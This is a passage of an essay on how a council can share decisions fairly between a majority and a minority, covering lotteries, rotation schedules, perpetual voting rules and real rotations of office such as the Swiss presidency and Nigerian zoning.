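Several critics think Dworkin misidentified what is wrong with the abortion law. Marmor (2004) argues in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?* that the problem is the lack of a good reason to distinguish women by their year of birth. A state may draw an arbitrary line when it needs one somewhere, such as a birth date that determines who can vote in the next election, but it doesn't need one here. A defender of lotteries could reply that sharing power with a lasting minority is a good reason to apply different rules at different times. But that reason is about groups, and a woman facing prison could still demand a reason that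 relates to her.

Westmoreland argues that justice does explain the objection. Dworkin's argument assumes that justice means having as few injustices as possible, which could require convicting an innocent person if that prevented more injustices than it caused. If justice instead forbids sacrificing one person to improve the total, the abortion law is unjust, and integrity isn't needed to explain the objection. The council would then have to keep basic rights out of the lottery, but would have no general reason to worry about a mixed set of decisions. Heitzig and colleagues set a similar limit when they recommend considering randomized methods for frequent decisions that are not momentous.

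Crowe, in *Dworkin on the Value of Integrity*, treats coherence as a means to other ends. A policy statement for a political party has to be consistent with the party's platform because it is supposed to carry out that platform. Crowe suggests that people likewise want laws to be coherent because they expect the legal system to serve certain basic principles. If he is right, coherence matters less for questions that involve no such principle, such as the programme at the council's hall. Dworkin himself applied integrity to matters of principle rather than ordinary policy.

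Marmor also argues that full coherence would be undesirable. People reasonably disagree about morality, and a state that made all its laws fit one moral doctrine would be imposing it on everyone who rejects it. This is Blue's best answer to Dworkin. The council's decisions would be perfectly coherent if Red won all 50, but sharing power naturally produces some inconsistency. The argument doesn't justify treating two identical garages differently, though, because the council can share power by drawing lots to choose the rule.

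### Forty years of reversals in American aid policy

The closest large-scale evidence on what happens when opposed plans take turns comes from elections in which rival parties alternate in power. Elections differ from lotteries in that voters can remove a party for governing badly, whereas drawing a ballot at random takes no account of how the previous holder of power governed.

The Mexico City policy is an unusually clear case of rival policies taking turns. Ronald Reagan's administration announced it in 1984, and it requires foreign organisations that want American aid to certify that they will not perform or promote abortion as a method of family planning. Democratic presidents rescinded it in 1993, 2009 and 2021, and Republican presidents reinstated it in 2001, 2017 and 2025. Bendavid, Avila and Miller (2011) note in *United States aid policy and induced abortion in sub-Saharan Africa*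 that new administrations typically decide on it in their first week.

Many of the organisations that lose money under the policy also supply contraceptives, so the policy could increase the number of abortions. *United States Aid Policy and Induced Abortion in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Brooks, Bendavid and Miller, 2019) tested this possibility with data on 26 countries from 1995 to 2014. Kelland reports that the data covered two changes of policy, when George W. Bush succeeded Bill Clinton and when Barack Obama succeeded Bush. The study compared countries that relied heavily on American aid for family planning with those that relied on it less.

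While the policy was in force, contraceptive use in the more reliant countries fell by 14 percent, pregnancies rose by 12 percent and abortions rose by 40 percent, according to Miller, Bendavid and Brooks's summary, *How US government restrictions on foreign aid for abortion services backfired* (2019). The pattern reversed after Obama rescinded the policy, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Mexico City Policy linked to 40% increase in abortions* (2019). The reversal makes it less likely that the two groups of countries were diverging for other reasons, though this evidence comes from only two policy changes. Commentators who had studied Zambia, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Mexico City Policy linked to 40% increase in abortions* (2019), also urged readers to consider local social, moral and political factors.

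The study is better evidence about the effects of the policy than about the harm caused by switching. It compares years with the policy to years without it, and the recovery after 2009 suggests that at least some of the damage did not last. To measure the harm caused by switching, researchers would have to compare countries that changed policy repeatedly with countries that kept one policy, whichever it was.

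Switching between policies appears to cause harm of its own. MSI Reproductive Choices, a British charity, told NPR that it lost 15 million dollars after the 2025 reinstatement and had to close half of its outreach teams in Zimbabwe (*Trump expands policy banning aid to groups abroad*, 2026). A later president could restore the money in a week, but the charity would still have to hire and train new teams.

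The Mexico City policy originally covered only aid for family planning. In his first term, Donald Trump extended it to almost all global health aid, on which the United States spent more than 7 billion dollars in 2017, according to Miller and colleagues. In January 2026 his second administration extended it to nearly all non-military foreign aid and added restrictions on promoting "gender ideology" and on diversity programmes. According to Block's *The Mexico City Policy* (2026), the new rules took effect on 26 February 2026 and also apply to American charities, international bodies and foreign governments. The health research organisation KFF estimates that they could affect nearly 40 billion dollars of aid in 160 countries, as cited in Roll Call's *‘Mexico City’ policy expansion to affect estimated $40B in aid* (2026).

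The effects of this version of the Mexico City policy will be hard to isolate. The Independent's *Human rights groups hit out at Trump expanding ‘Mexico City’ abortion policy* (2026) reports that the Trump administration also froze foreign aid, made large cuts and dismantled the main American aid agency.

### What each side does while it holds power

Economic theory suggests that alternation can make governments either wasteful or moderate. In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990), Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini model two parties that want to spend public money on different things and may lose office at the next election. The party in power borrows too much because it chooses how to spend the loan, while its opponent may have to repay part of it. Debt is higher when the parties disagree more and when the party in power is less likely to keep office.

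The same temptation would arise in the council. Suppose it has 100,000 dollars to spend in each of two periods, and the winner of the first draw can borrow against the second period's budget. Each side cares only about its own projects, and the value it gets from them rises with the square root of the amount spent. Red, with a 60 percent chance of winning again, would borrow about 47,000 dollars. Blue, with a 40 percent chance, would borrow about 72,000. A side that was certain to win again would borrow nothing. The council should therefore bar the winner of a draw from borrowing against later periods or signing contracts that outlast its block. Long blocks make the problem less frequent, but it still arises near the end of each one.

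Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Faruk Gul describe a more hopeful possibility in *The Dynamics of Political Compromise* (2000). In their model, two parties repeatedly divide a fixed sum. The party in power can take all of it, but may leave something for its opponent because it expects to be out of power one day and wants the same treatment.

With the same square-root values and no borrowing, both sides in the council would gain from such an arrangement. If the winner of each draw spends all 100,000 dollars on its own projects, Red gets 60 percent of the value of a full budget on average, and Blue gets 40 percent. If they instead divide the money 60/40 every period, whoever wins the draw, Red gets 77 percent and Blue 63 percent.

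The agreement has to hold even when one side wins a draw and could take everything. Suppose a single breach would end cooperation for good. Blue, which has more to gain from a breach, would keep to the agreement if the chance of the series continuing for another period were always at least 61 percent. With ten-period blocks, Blue could take the whole budget for ten periods before Red could retaliate, so the chance of continuing from each period to the next would have to be at least 95 percent.

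Blocks of time long enough for a plan to work can make voluntary compromise harder to sustain. A council that uses such blocks should therefore write a minimum budget for the losing side into its rules before the first draw.

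## Replacing independent draws with a schedule or a running account

Long blocks give a plan time to work, but they leave few draws to even out the shares. The council faces this trade-off only because each draw is independent of the ones before it. If the council keeps track of what each group has won, it can give Blue four of every ten blocks.

### A fixed schedule

The council can run a schedule from a simple credit account:

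1. Before each decision, add each group's share of the council to its credit, 0.6 for Red and 0.4 for Blue.
2. Let the group with the most credit decide.
3. Deduct one from that group's credit.

| Decision | Red's credit | Blue's credit | Who decides | Credits afterwards (Red, Blue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Red | −0.4, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Blue | 0.2, −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Red | −0.2, 0.2 |
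| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Blue | 0.4, −0.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | Red | 0, 0 |

Both credits are then back at zero, so the order repeats every five decisions. Blue wins exactly 20 of the 50 questions, never loses more than two in a row, and is never more than 0.4 of a decision away from its quota. People who serve for only part of the series also do well. For example, in a department that hires one person a year, a 40 percent group would get exactly four hires in any ten consecutive years.

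The cycle can be much longer for other group sizes. *Discrete low-discrepancy sequences* (2009) shows, for a related method, that the cycle lasts until every group's quota is a whole number. If one Blue left the council, the split would be 60 to 39 and the cycle would take 33 decisions.

Even spacing has a drawback when plans need time to work. Control changes hands at 80 percent of turns under this schedule, compared with 48 percent under independent draws, so the council would spend more periods getting plans started. It could instead use the order Red, Red, Red, Blue, Blue, in which control changes hands twice every five turns, but Blue would fall up to 1.2 decisions behind its quota before catching up.

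### Tijdeman's theorem

With several groups, it is less obvious that a schedule can keep each one close to its quota. Robert Tijdeman named this problem in *The Chairman assignment problem* (1980). He imagined a union of states that chooses a chairman every year, and wanted each state's total number of chairmen to stay proportional to its weight at all times.

Berthé, Carton and colleagues (2024), in *A dynamical view of Tijdeman's solution of the chairman assignment problem*, trace the mathematical question to papers Harald Niederreiter published in 1972. Tijdeman proved in 1973 that some schedule always keeps every group within one decision of its quota. H. G. Meijer found the exact bound in the same year, and Tijdeman's 1980 paper gave a fast procedure for meeting it. With *m* groups, no group is ever further from its quota than

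1 − 1/(2*m* − 2).

This bound is half a decision for two groups, 0.75 for three and 0.83 for four, and it approaches one as the number of groups grows. For some sets of shares, no schedule can do better.

*Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling* (Liu and Reis, 2025) describes an easy-to-follow version of the procedure. Each group's deadline is the decision at which its credit would reach one if it won nothing in the meantime. Among the groups that are not in debt, the one with the earliest deadline decides. A simple form of this rule keeps every group within one decision of its quota, and slightly different thresholds give the exact bound.

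A group can't get more than one decision ahead, because it can win only when it is not in debt. We can show that it can't fall more than one behind by assuming that a group did and going back to the last decision that went to a group whose deadline was still to come, or to the start of the series if there was none. At that point, every group with an earlier deadline must have been in debt or at zero, or it would have gone first. Those groups then won every later decision and still ended with credit left over. That is impossible, because their shares of each decision add up to at most one, so they can't have earned more decisions than the council made.

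The procedure requires future shares to set its deadlines. The credit account doesn't, but its guarantee is weaker when there are many groups and their sizes change. Suppose a council has four factions of 25 members, and each faction quits after winning a decision. Each remaining faction's share rises from a quarter to a third and then to a half. After three decisions, the last faction has won nothing, although its shares add up to 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2, or about 1.08 decisions. Coppersmith, Nowicki and colleagues (2005), in *The Optimality of the On-Line Greedy Algorithm*, prove that for *m* groups, the credit account's worst gap between a group's total share and its wins is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, and that no rule that receives the shares one decision at a time can guarantee a smaller one. For two or three groups, the gap stays below one.

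Liu and Reis also extended Tijdeman's theorem to decisions of unequal importance. The council charges the winner the decision's weight instead of one, and the largest possible gap is the same fraction of the heaviest decision's weight. If ten of the 50 questions count five times as much as the others, Blue's quota is 36 of the 90 units of weight, and it ends within 2.5 units of that. Blue therefore gets between 37 and 43 percent of the total weight, whereas under independent draws it would usually get between about 22 and 58 percent. The result is less useful for the road past Blue's houses, because if the road has a weight of 50, the gap can be as large as 25 ordinary questions. Red and Blue must also agree on one set of weights.

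### Linked draws

Under the fixed schedule, Blue has no chance on the first question and can fairly complain if that question is important. The council can use a single random number for the whole series to give Blue a 40 percent chance on every question and still control the total.

An official draws a number *U* between 0 and 1. Blue gets decision *t* if a whole number falls between *U* + 0.4(*t* − 1) and *U* + 0.4*t*, counting the upper end but not the lower. Otherwise Red gets it. Suppose *U* is 0.3. Adding 0.4 each time gives 0.7, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.3. The sum passes 1 at the second decision and 2 at the fifth, so Blue gets those two decisions.

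Each step covers a stretch of length 0.4, and *U* sets its position at random, so it contains a whole number 40 percent of the time. After *t* decisions, the steps together cover a stretch of length 0.4*t*, and the count of whole numbers in it is 0.4*t* rounded up or down. Blue's total is therefore always less than one decision from its quota, and so is Red's, since Red wins every decision Blue does not.

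| Value of *U* | Decision 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Red | Red | Blue | Red | Blue |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Red | Blue | Red | Red | Blue |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Red | Blue | Red | Blue | Red |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Blue | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| 0.8 to 1 | Blue | Red | Blue | Red | Red |

The five rows are equally likely, and Blue appears twice in every column. The middle row is the fixed schedule, and the others are the same cycle started at different points.

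Even if the official keeps *U* secret, members can work out the row after at most four decisions and predict the rest of the series. To prevent this, the official can draw a new *U* after every five decisions. Each set of five contains exactly two Blue wins, so the totals stay just as close to the quotas. Members could still predict some results within a set because, for example, no row of the table has Blue winning two consecutive decisions.

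### Linked draws for several groups

Drawing a separate *U* for each group does not work with three or more groups. With groups of 40, 40 and 20 percent, 29 percent of decisions would have no winner and another 26 percent would have two or more. The draws therefore have to depend on one another across groups as well as over time.

The mathematician Geoffrey Grimmett solved part of this problem in 2004, for seats in a legislature. *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* (Gölz, Peters and Procaccia, 2022) describes his method. An official puts the states in random order and lays their quotas end to end along a line, starting at a random point between 0 and 1. Each state gets one seat for every whole number in its stretch. After the 2020 census, New York's quota was 26.56 seats. It received 26, and would have kept its 27th if the census had counted 89 more residents. Under Grimmett's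 lottery, it would have had a 56 percent chance of 27 seats, and 89 more residents would have barely changed that chance.

Grimmett's method could settle how many of 50 decisions each group gets, but not in what order. Gölz and colleagues' *cumulative rounding* also sets the order. It starts with each group's chance on each decision and randomly shifts these chances up or down until every one is zero or one. Whenever it raises a group's chance on one decision, it lowers a rival's chance on that decision and offsets these changes on other decisions. For two equal groups and two decisions, this amounts to tossing a coin for the first decision and giving the other group the second.

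Under cumulative rounding, every group has exactly its proportional chance of winning each decision, and its running total of wins is always its quota rounded up or down. This helps small groups most. A group with 5 percent support is certain to win at least once in any 40 consecutive decisions, whereas under independent draws it has a 13 percent chance of winning none of them.

Gölz and colleagues apply cumulative rounding to a proposal by the political scientists Hubertus Buchstein and Michael Hein, who wanted to reduce the European Commission to 15 members and hold a weighted lottery every five years to choose which countries fill the seats. In a later simulation, Buchstein, Hein and a colleague found that independent lotteries would take 150 years to reach a 99 percent chance that every member state had sent at least one commissioner. Cumulative rounding would guarantee every state at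 least one commissioner within 55 years.

Gölz and colleagues also strengthened a result by Michel Balinski and Peyton Young about changing populations. No method that always gives groups their quotas rounded up or down can guarantee that a growing group won't lose a seat while a shrinking one gains one. Randomizing doesn't help if the guarantee has to hold for the seats actually drawn. A council should settle its membership figures before drawing, so that no faction can demand a recount once it knows a recount would help it. *Monotone Randomized Apportionment* (2024) points out that each party's expected number of seats still responds sensibly to votes under Grimmett's approach. *Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity* (2026) examines a stronger condition that also covers coalitions of parties.

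### Giving more weight to people who have lost

A schedule works only if the council knows which groups exist. In *perpetual voting*, which Lackner introduced in 2020, the council instead keeps an account for each voter. Voters tick the options they approve, and their past wins and losses affect how much their ballots count.

One of his rules, Perpetual Consensus, gives every voter an initial weight of 1. The option whose supporters have the highest total weight wins, counting only supporters whose weight is above zero. In a council of 100, the winning option's supporters then lose 100 units in total, split equally among them, and every member gains one unit.

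On the first question, Red has 60 units and Blue has 40, so Red wins. Each Red gives up 1.67 units and receives one, leaving 0.33. Each Blue also receives one and now has 2. On the next question, Red's total is 20 and Blue's is 80, so Blue wins. If the groups never change, these totals are 100 times the credits in the first table, and the rule produces the same order of Red, Blue, Red, Blue, Red. The rule also works when people regroup, because a Red who often loses on questions that divide the council along other lines builds up weight, which a schedule for Red and Blue would never give her.

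Lackner checked eight rules for three properties. First, when preferences never change, each group should win in proportion to its size. Second, adding a question everyone agrees on should not affect the other results. Third, there should be a limit on how long any voter can go without a win. Only Perpetual Consensus had all three, though the limit he proved for it is loose, since with 100 voters it rules out only losing runs of 2,575 decisions or more.

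In his 10,000 simulated series, he also measured how evenly each rule spread influence, counting a win that ten people share as a tenth of a win for each. Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota, which weights voters by how far they are behind their quotas, did best. Random serial dictatorship did badly, as it had at giving voters their quotas. These comparisons assume honest voting, which random serial dictatorship gives voters a reason to do and the perpetual rules often don't, so the perpetual rules' advantage might be smaller in a real council.

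No rule can guarantee every individual her quota. Suppose eight voters face three yes-or-no questions, and each has a different combination of answers. Whatever the group decides, one voter loses all three, even though her side has half the voters on each question. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) looks at how often a rule must disappoint individual voters, but much of the later research concerns guarantees for groups.

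*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* identifies rules that protect any group whose members agree often enough, even if no one has identified the group. If 40 percent of voters agree on 20 of 50 questions, a rule called Perpetual Phragmén ensures that at least eight of the 50 decisions satisfy someone in the group. A different member may be satisfied each time, so no single member is guaranteed eight satisfying decisions. Borodin and Lueger (2026) report in *Online Temporal Voting* that no rule that decides questions as they arise can always ensure that every such group has at least one member who is satisfied by eight decisions.

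### What the council gives up

The table compares the methods for the Red and Blue council over 50 contested questions.

| Method | Blue's wins | Needs a list of groups? | Can members foresee who will win? | Can lying on a ballot pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | Usually 13 to 27 | No | No | No |
| Fixed schedule | 20 | Yes | Yes | No, once the groups are fixed |
| Linked draws, one *U* | 20 | Yes | After at most four decisions | No, once the groups are fixed |
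| Perpetual Consensus | 20 | No | Largely, from the accounts | Yes |

If the council uses a list of groups, somebody has to decide who belongs to Blue and who speaks for it. Suppose ten of the 40 Blues always disagree with the other 30 about housing. If Blue decides how to use its turns by an internal majority vote, the ten never win a housing question and become a lasting minority within the Blue minority. When an official draws ballots instead, the ten win a tenth of the time without having to register as a group.

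Predictable turns give power to whoever sets the agenda. Suppose again that ten of the 50 questions matter five times as much as the others. If a Red chair schedules all ten for Red's turns, Blue still wins 20 decisions, but they make up only 22 percent of the total stake. A Blue chair could raise Blue's share to 67 percent by scheduling all ten for Blue's turns. Under independent draws, the order of the questions does not affect anyone's expected share.

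The council could remove the chair's advantage by putting the questions in random order. Blue could then expect 40 percent of the stake, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, compared with 9 under independent draws. When stakes are unequal, a schedule therefore reduces the variation by only about a third. Counting heavier questions at their full weight in the running account would reduce it further, but the two sides would then argue over the weights.

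A chair can also manipulate some perpetual rules by adding questions on which everyone agrees. Under Lackner's Perpetual PAV, a voter who has won *w* times has a weight of 1/(*w* + 1). With no earlier votes, Red wins the first contested question and Blue wins the second. If the council first passes ten unanimous motions, they count as ten wins for every voter, and Red then wins six contested questions before Blue wins one. This manipulation does not work under Perpetual Consensus, which ignores unanimous motions.

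The rule is still open to what economists call *free-riding*. Suppose everyone wants to repair the hall's roof, but the Blues vote against it because they know it will pass anyway. The rule records a win for Red alone and counts it only against Red. If ten of the 50 questions were like this and Blue timed its false votes well, it could win 20 of the other 40 questions instead of 16 and still get the roof repaired. If Blue misjudged the timing, its extra weight could defeat the repair. If the Reds also voted falsely on the same question, nobody would vote for the repair.

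*Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) studies two broad families of rules that take account of how often voters win. It proves that voters can gain by free-riding under every rule in those families except the one that simply enacts the option with the most approvals. When the council decides questions one at a time, free-riding can also leave voters worse off, and working out whether it will help requires knowing how everyone will vote later. In the paper's simulations, free-riding helped more often than it hurt, but the risk of harm was substantial.

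Borodin and Lueger show that under Perpetual Phragmén, a voter can't improve the result of the current question by lying, so any gain has to come from later ones. That may be enough where members care mainly about the present question, but parties that plan ahead will also care about later ones. Borodin and Lueger also show that Serial Dictator, in which voters take turns deciding, is fully strategy-proof. It gives groups the same protection as Perpetual Phragmén, apart from a shortfall that doesn't grow with the number of decisions.

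A council could combine turns with chance by putting all 100 members' names in a drum, drawing one for each decision, and not returning any until the drum is empty. Blue would then decide exactly 40 of every 100 questions. Over 50 questions, the standard deviation of its wins would be about 2.5, compared with 3.5 under independent draws. Nobody would need a list of groups or have a reason to lie, because past votes would not affect who was drawn. But an official would have to know which ballot belonged to the member drawn, so voting could not be fully secret. As the drum emptied, a chair who kept track of the remaining names could also guess more accurately which side would decide next.

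## How rotation of office has worked in real institutions

Red can stay in the chair even when a running account shows that Blue's turn has come. Several countries and international bodies have had to solve this problem, some for more than a century.

| Office | Who takes turns | Length of a turn | Size of shares | Power of the office | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss presidency | Seven members of the government | 1 year | Equal | Chairs meetings | Almost always kept since the 1890s |
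| Presidency of the Council of the EU | 27 member states | 6 months | Equal | Chairs most meetings | Kept, though Britain gave up its 2017 turn |
| Malaysian monarchy | Nine hereditary rulers | 5 years | Equal | Mostly ceremonial | Kept |
| Chair of Bosnia's presidency | A Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb | 8 months | Equal | Chairs a joint presidency | Kept, despite boycotts |
| Comorian presidency | Three islands | 4 years, later 5 | Equal until 2018 | Runs the government | Kept until 2018, then postponed |
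| Nigerian presidency | North and south, by custom | Usually 8 years | Equal | Runs the government | Broken in 2011, disputed in 2023 |
| Israeli premiership, 1984 | Two parties | About 2 years | Equal | Runs the government | Kept |
| Israeli premiership, 2020 | Two parties | 18 months | Equal | Runs the government | Collapsed before the handover |
| Irish premiership, 2020 and 2025 | Two parties | 2 to 3 years | Roughly by seats | Runs the government | Kept in 2022, next due in 2027 |
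| Votes at the European Central Bank | 21 national governors | 1 month | Partly by size | One vote on interest rates | In use since 2015 |

### Why a holder would leave

Suppose two parties alternate in an office. A term in office is worth 1 to a party, and a term out of office is worth 0. After each term, another follows with probability *d*. When a party's term ends, it can hand over the office, or it can refuse and get one extra term, which ends the arrangement. Let *w* be the average value it can expect from each term after the extra one.

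A party that hands over gets nothing in the coming term, 1 in the next if there is one, nothing in the term after that, and so on. This is worth *d* + *d*³ + *d*⁵ + …, or *d*/(1 − *d*²). Refusing is worth 1 + *dw*/(1 − *d*). Handing over is therefore at least as good when

*d*(1 + *d*)(1 − *w*) ≥ 1.

*d* has to be at least 62 percent if a breakdown would leave the party with nothing, and at least 76 percent if it would leave the party with a quarter of the value of office. If a breakdown would leave the party with half or more, no probability is high enough, because alternating gives the party only half. When everyone knows that no further term is coming, *d* is zero and the party in office gains nothing by leaving.

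In the Red and Blue council, Red would win every vote without the rotation, so *w* is 1 for Red, and Red would never give up a turn just to protect its later ones. This is close to Guinier's point about permanent majorities. For the rotation to last, Red has to care about fairness, or something else has to deter Red from refusing to give up a turn, such as a court or the risk that Blue will walk out.

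A party is more willing to hand over office if it keeps some benefits after leaving. If a term out of office is worth half as much as a term in office, and a term after a breakdown is again worth a quarter as much, the probability required to make handing over worthwhile falls from 76 percent to 46 percent.

### Turn-taking in the laboratory

In *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, Cason, Lau and Mui (2012) tested how much it matters what a player loses by giving way. They paired 192 students in Hong Kong, who chose between a good and a bad fishing spot in each round. A player alone at a spot got its full value, and two players at the same spot split it. After each round, a die roll gave a 9 in 10 chance of another round. Each student played seven matches, always with a new partner.

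In one version, the good spot was worth 98 and the bad one 42. A player who followed her partner to the good spot would get 49, so she gave up only 7 by taking the bad one. In the other version, the spots were worth 120 and 20, and she gave up 40. In theory, turn-taking can last if the chance of another round is at least 1/7 in the first version and 2/3 in the second, and it was possible in both. Among matches that lasted more than four rounds, pairs took turns in 40 percent of those in the first version and 19 percent of those in the second.

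The rates rose with experience, reaching 52 and 24 percent by the last two matches. Two players who had both taken turns with earlier partners always took turns with each other. This may be partly because cooperative people were more likely to have had that experience. Pairs that began taking turns very rarely stopped, but most pairs never began, since grabbing the good spot every time is also stable.

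Turn-taking also requires someone to go first. *Achieving Intertemporal Efficiency and Symmetry through Intratemporal Asymmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2003) models two players who choose at random until their choices differ, and then alternate. A council can settle who goes first more quickly by tossing a coin.

People are less willing to take turns on a fixed schedule when some rounds matter more than others. In *Which Way to Cooperate* (Kaplan and Ruffle, 2011), fixed pairs played 80 rounds of a game in which each player privately received a number from 1 to 5 and then decided whether to enter. A player who entered alone earned her number, and if both entered, each earned a third of her own number. Only three of 62 pairs took turns. Most players entered when their numbers were high and stayed out when they were low.

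Kaplan and Ruffle then added 100 to every number, so that all rounds were worth about the same. After this change, 73 percent of players took turns if they learned their partner's number after each round, and 64 percent did if they never learned it. So in a council where the road matters far more than the hall's opening hours, members may prefer to give way on the issues they care about least, regardless of whose turn it is.

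When players could see each other's numbers afterwards, they stayed out about 40 percent of the time for most of this second version, but this fell to 23 percent in round 79 and 5 percent in round 80 as the game ended. But Sibly and Tisdell (2018), in *Cooperation and turn taking in finitely-repeated prisoners' dilemmas*, found that half of their pairs took turns in a game with a known end. Of all pairs, 37.5 percent kept it up through the final round, so some people evidently honour a turn even when they have nothing left to gain from it.

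### Offices that cost little to give up

A Swiss president gives up very little at the end of the year, because she keeps her department and her vote. Seven councillors govern the country together, and parliament elects one of them as president each December. Swissinfo's *Warum die Schweiz kein Staatsoberhaupt hat* explains that the president leads the weekly meetings and represents the government but continues to run a department, and that the seven still decide by majority.

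Swiss law bars a president only from re-election for the following year, so the rotation of the presidency among all seven members of the Federal Council is a custom. According to the Federal Council, parliament used to choose the members it most admired. Karl Schenk and Emil Welti were each president six times, while Wilhelm Naeff was president once in 27 years on the council.

That changed after the dominant Radicals admitted their first outsider, the Catholic conservative Josef Zemp, in 1891. They insisted that he learn the job before becoming president, and choosing presidents by seniority became the unwritten rule, which came to guarantee outsiders a turn. Parliament made an exception for reasons of foreign policy when it elected Gustave Ador president for 1919, only months after he joined the government. But it chose Guy Parmelin for 2026 because it was his turn, as Bloomberg's *Swiss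 Parliament Elects Economy Chief Parmelin as President* reported.

Customs of this kind are not always followed, even in Switzerland. The vice-president of the country's supreme court usually becomes its president, but in October 2026 the judges voted in secret to propose someone else, according to Cash's *Bundesgericht*.

The presidency of the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet, is another office that a country can leave without losing much, because the country keeps its vote whether or not it presides. The Lithuanian Ministry of Environment's *Presidency of the Council of the European Union* describes how countries also work in groups of three on a shared 18-month agenda. This limits the changes of direction that rotation can cause.

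Hungary's turn in 2024 tested this arrangement. The European Parliament had declared in 2022 that Hungary was no longer a democracy (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). In 2023 it voted 442 to 144 to question whether Hungary could credibly hold the presidency, in a resolution that Euronews (2023) described as symbolic. Parliament repeated the criticism in April 2024 by 399 votes to 117 (European Parliament, *Rule of Law in Hungary*).

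Hungary took over the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in July 2024 despite the European Parliament's objections. The European Commission sent officials instead of commissioners to some meetings after Prime Minister Viktor Orbán visited Moscow, and Poland took its turn on schedule in January 2025. The Parliament had no power to cancel Hungary's turn, and the national governments could have changed the order but did not. A lasting minority would want the same protection, since a turn is worth little if the majority can cancel it whenever it disapproves of the next holder. But the protection also covers members whom the others have good reason to distrust.

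In Malaysia, nine hereditary rulers elect one of themselves king for five years. They vote in secret and can reject a candidate, but since the first cycle ended in 1994 they have followed its order. A king who leaves office still rules his own state. The office is mostly ceremonial, although the king's choice of prime minister mattered between 2020 and 2022, when no party had a clear majority. When the ruler of Kelantan abdicated as king in 2019, about two years into his term, the order had already settled who came next. The ruler of Pahang began a full term, and Kelantan lost the rest of its turn.

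### Presidencies worth keeping

Nigeria had no rule for what happened to a region's turn when a president died in office. Its constitution doesn't require the presidency to alternate between north and south, but party leaders adopted the practice, known as *zoning*, when military rule ended in 1999. Olusegun Obasanjo, a southerner, served eight years. His northern successor, Umaru Yar'Adua, died in 2010 during his first term, and the southern vice-president, Goodluck Jonathan, took over. Many northerners believed that the north was still owed the rest of its turn, but Jonathan ran in 2011 and won. Human Rights Watch counted more than 800 deaths in the riots that followed, although allegations of fraud also contributed to the violence.

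Muhammadu Buhari, a northerner, defeated Jonathan in 2015 and served eight years. For the 2023 election, the ruling party nominated a southerner, Bola Tinubu, but the main opposition party again chose a northerner. Five of its governors refused to back him, and Tinubu won. Zoning therefore survives partly because breaking it can split a party. Zoning also leaves groups within each region to compete for the region's turn, and many Igbo politicians from the south-east complain that their area has not held the presidency since 1999.

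The Comoros, a country of three islands in the Indian Ocean, wrote rotation into its constitution in 2001, after two of the islands tried to secede. The presidency was to move from island to island every four years. Azali Assoumani, from Grande Comore, handed power to a president from Anjouan in 2006. That president's supporters extended his term, and Mohéli received its turn a year late, in 2011.

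Azali returned to office in 2016, when Grande Comore's turn came again. A 2018 referendum, which the opposition boycotted, then allowed a president to serve two consecutive five-year terms before the presidency passed to another island. Anjouan had been due to hold it from 2021, and fighting broke out there in October 2018. Azali won elections in 2019 and 2024, so Anjouan must wait until at least 2029.

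In 2006, Azali gave up power under the same constitution that he changed in 2018. One possible reason for the difference, based on the model, is that an island can wait ten years for its next turn, but the leader who has to resign on its behalf may not be able to. Under the old order, Grande Comore's next turn would have come in 2031, when Azali would have been 72.

Bosnia and Herzegovina avoids part of this problem by dividing the office. Under the constitution in the 1995 peace agreement, a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb form a joint presidency, and each can challenge decisions that threaten the vital interests of their part of the country. The chair rotates among them every eight months, and it continued to rotate after Bosnian Serb leaders began boycotting state institutions in July 2021.

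Disputes over Bosnia's rotating presidency have mostly been about who gets a place in the rotation. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Bosnia discriminated against Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, because neither could stand for the presidency. The rule that excluded them was still in place at the 2022 election. Many Croats also object that the larger Bosniak electorate can decide who fills the Croat seat, since voters from both groups choose from the same list of candidates. Any rota based on fixed groups needs to settle how to treat people outside those groups and who elects each group's representative.

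### Deals with a single handover

When two parties agree to split the office of prime minister within one parliamentary term, the first prime minister has no later turn to lose by refusing to step down. The deal holds only if the first party would lose something else by breaking it.

After Israel's 1984 election, neither Labor nor Likud could easily govern without the other. Shimon Peres of Labor was prime minister for two years, then handed over to Likud's Yitzhak Shamir in October 1986. Peres became foreign minister, and Labor stayed in government.

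In 2020, Benjamin Netanyahu and Benny Gantz made a similar agreement to take turns as Israel's prime minister, and changed the law to protect it. Gantz was due to take over in November 2021. He would become caretaker prime minister if Netanyahu brought the government down in most ways, but not if parliament failed to pass a budget. Parliament missed the budget deadline in December 2020, which triggered an election and left Netanyahu in office in the meantime. When the next coalition collapsed in 2022, by contrast, Naftali Bennett did hand over to Yair Lapid, more than a year early.

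In 2020, Ireland's two largest centre-right parties, Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, agreed to each hold the office of prime minister for about half the term. Micheál Martin of Fianna Fáil handed over to Leo Varadkar in December 2022, two days later than planned so that Martin could attend a European summit, and became deputy prime minister. If Martin had refused to hand over, the coalition would probably have collapsed and his party would have lost its place in government. The parties made another agreement in January 2025, which gives Fianna Fáil the office until November 2027 and Fine Gael the rest of the term. The possibility of a second deal may have given Martin another reason to keep his word in 2022, though neither party could count on one.

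### Turns in proportion to size

Most of these rotations give equal turns to groups of very different sizes. Mohéli has about 7 percent of the Comoros' people but was promised a third of the presidencies. Germany and Malta each preside over the Council of the EU for six months in every thirteen and a half years. If turns were proportional to population, Germany would preside about once every three years and Malta about once every 400.

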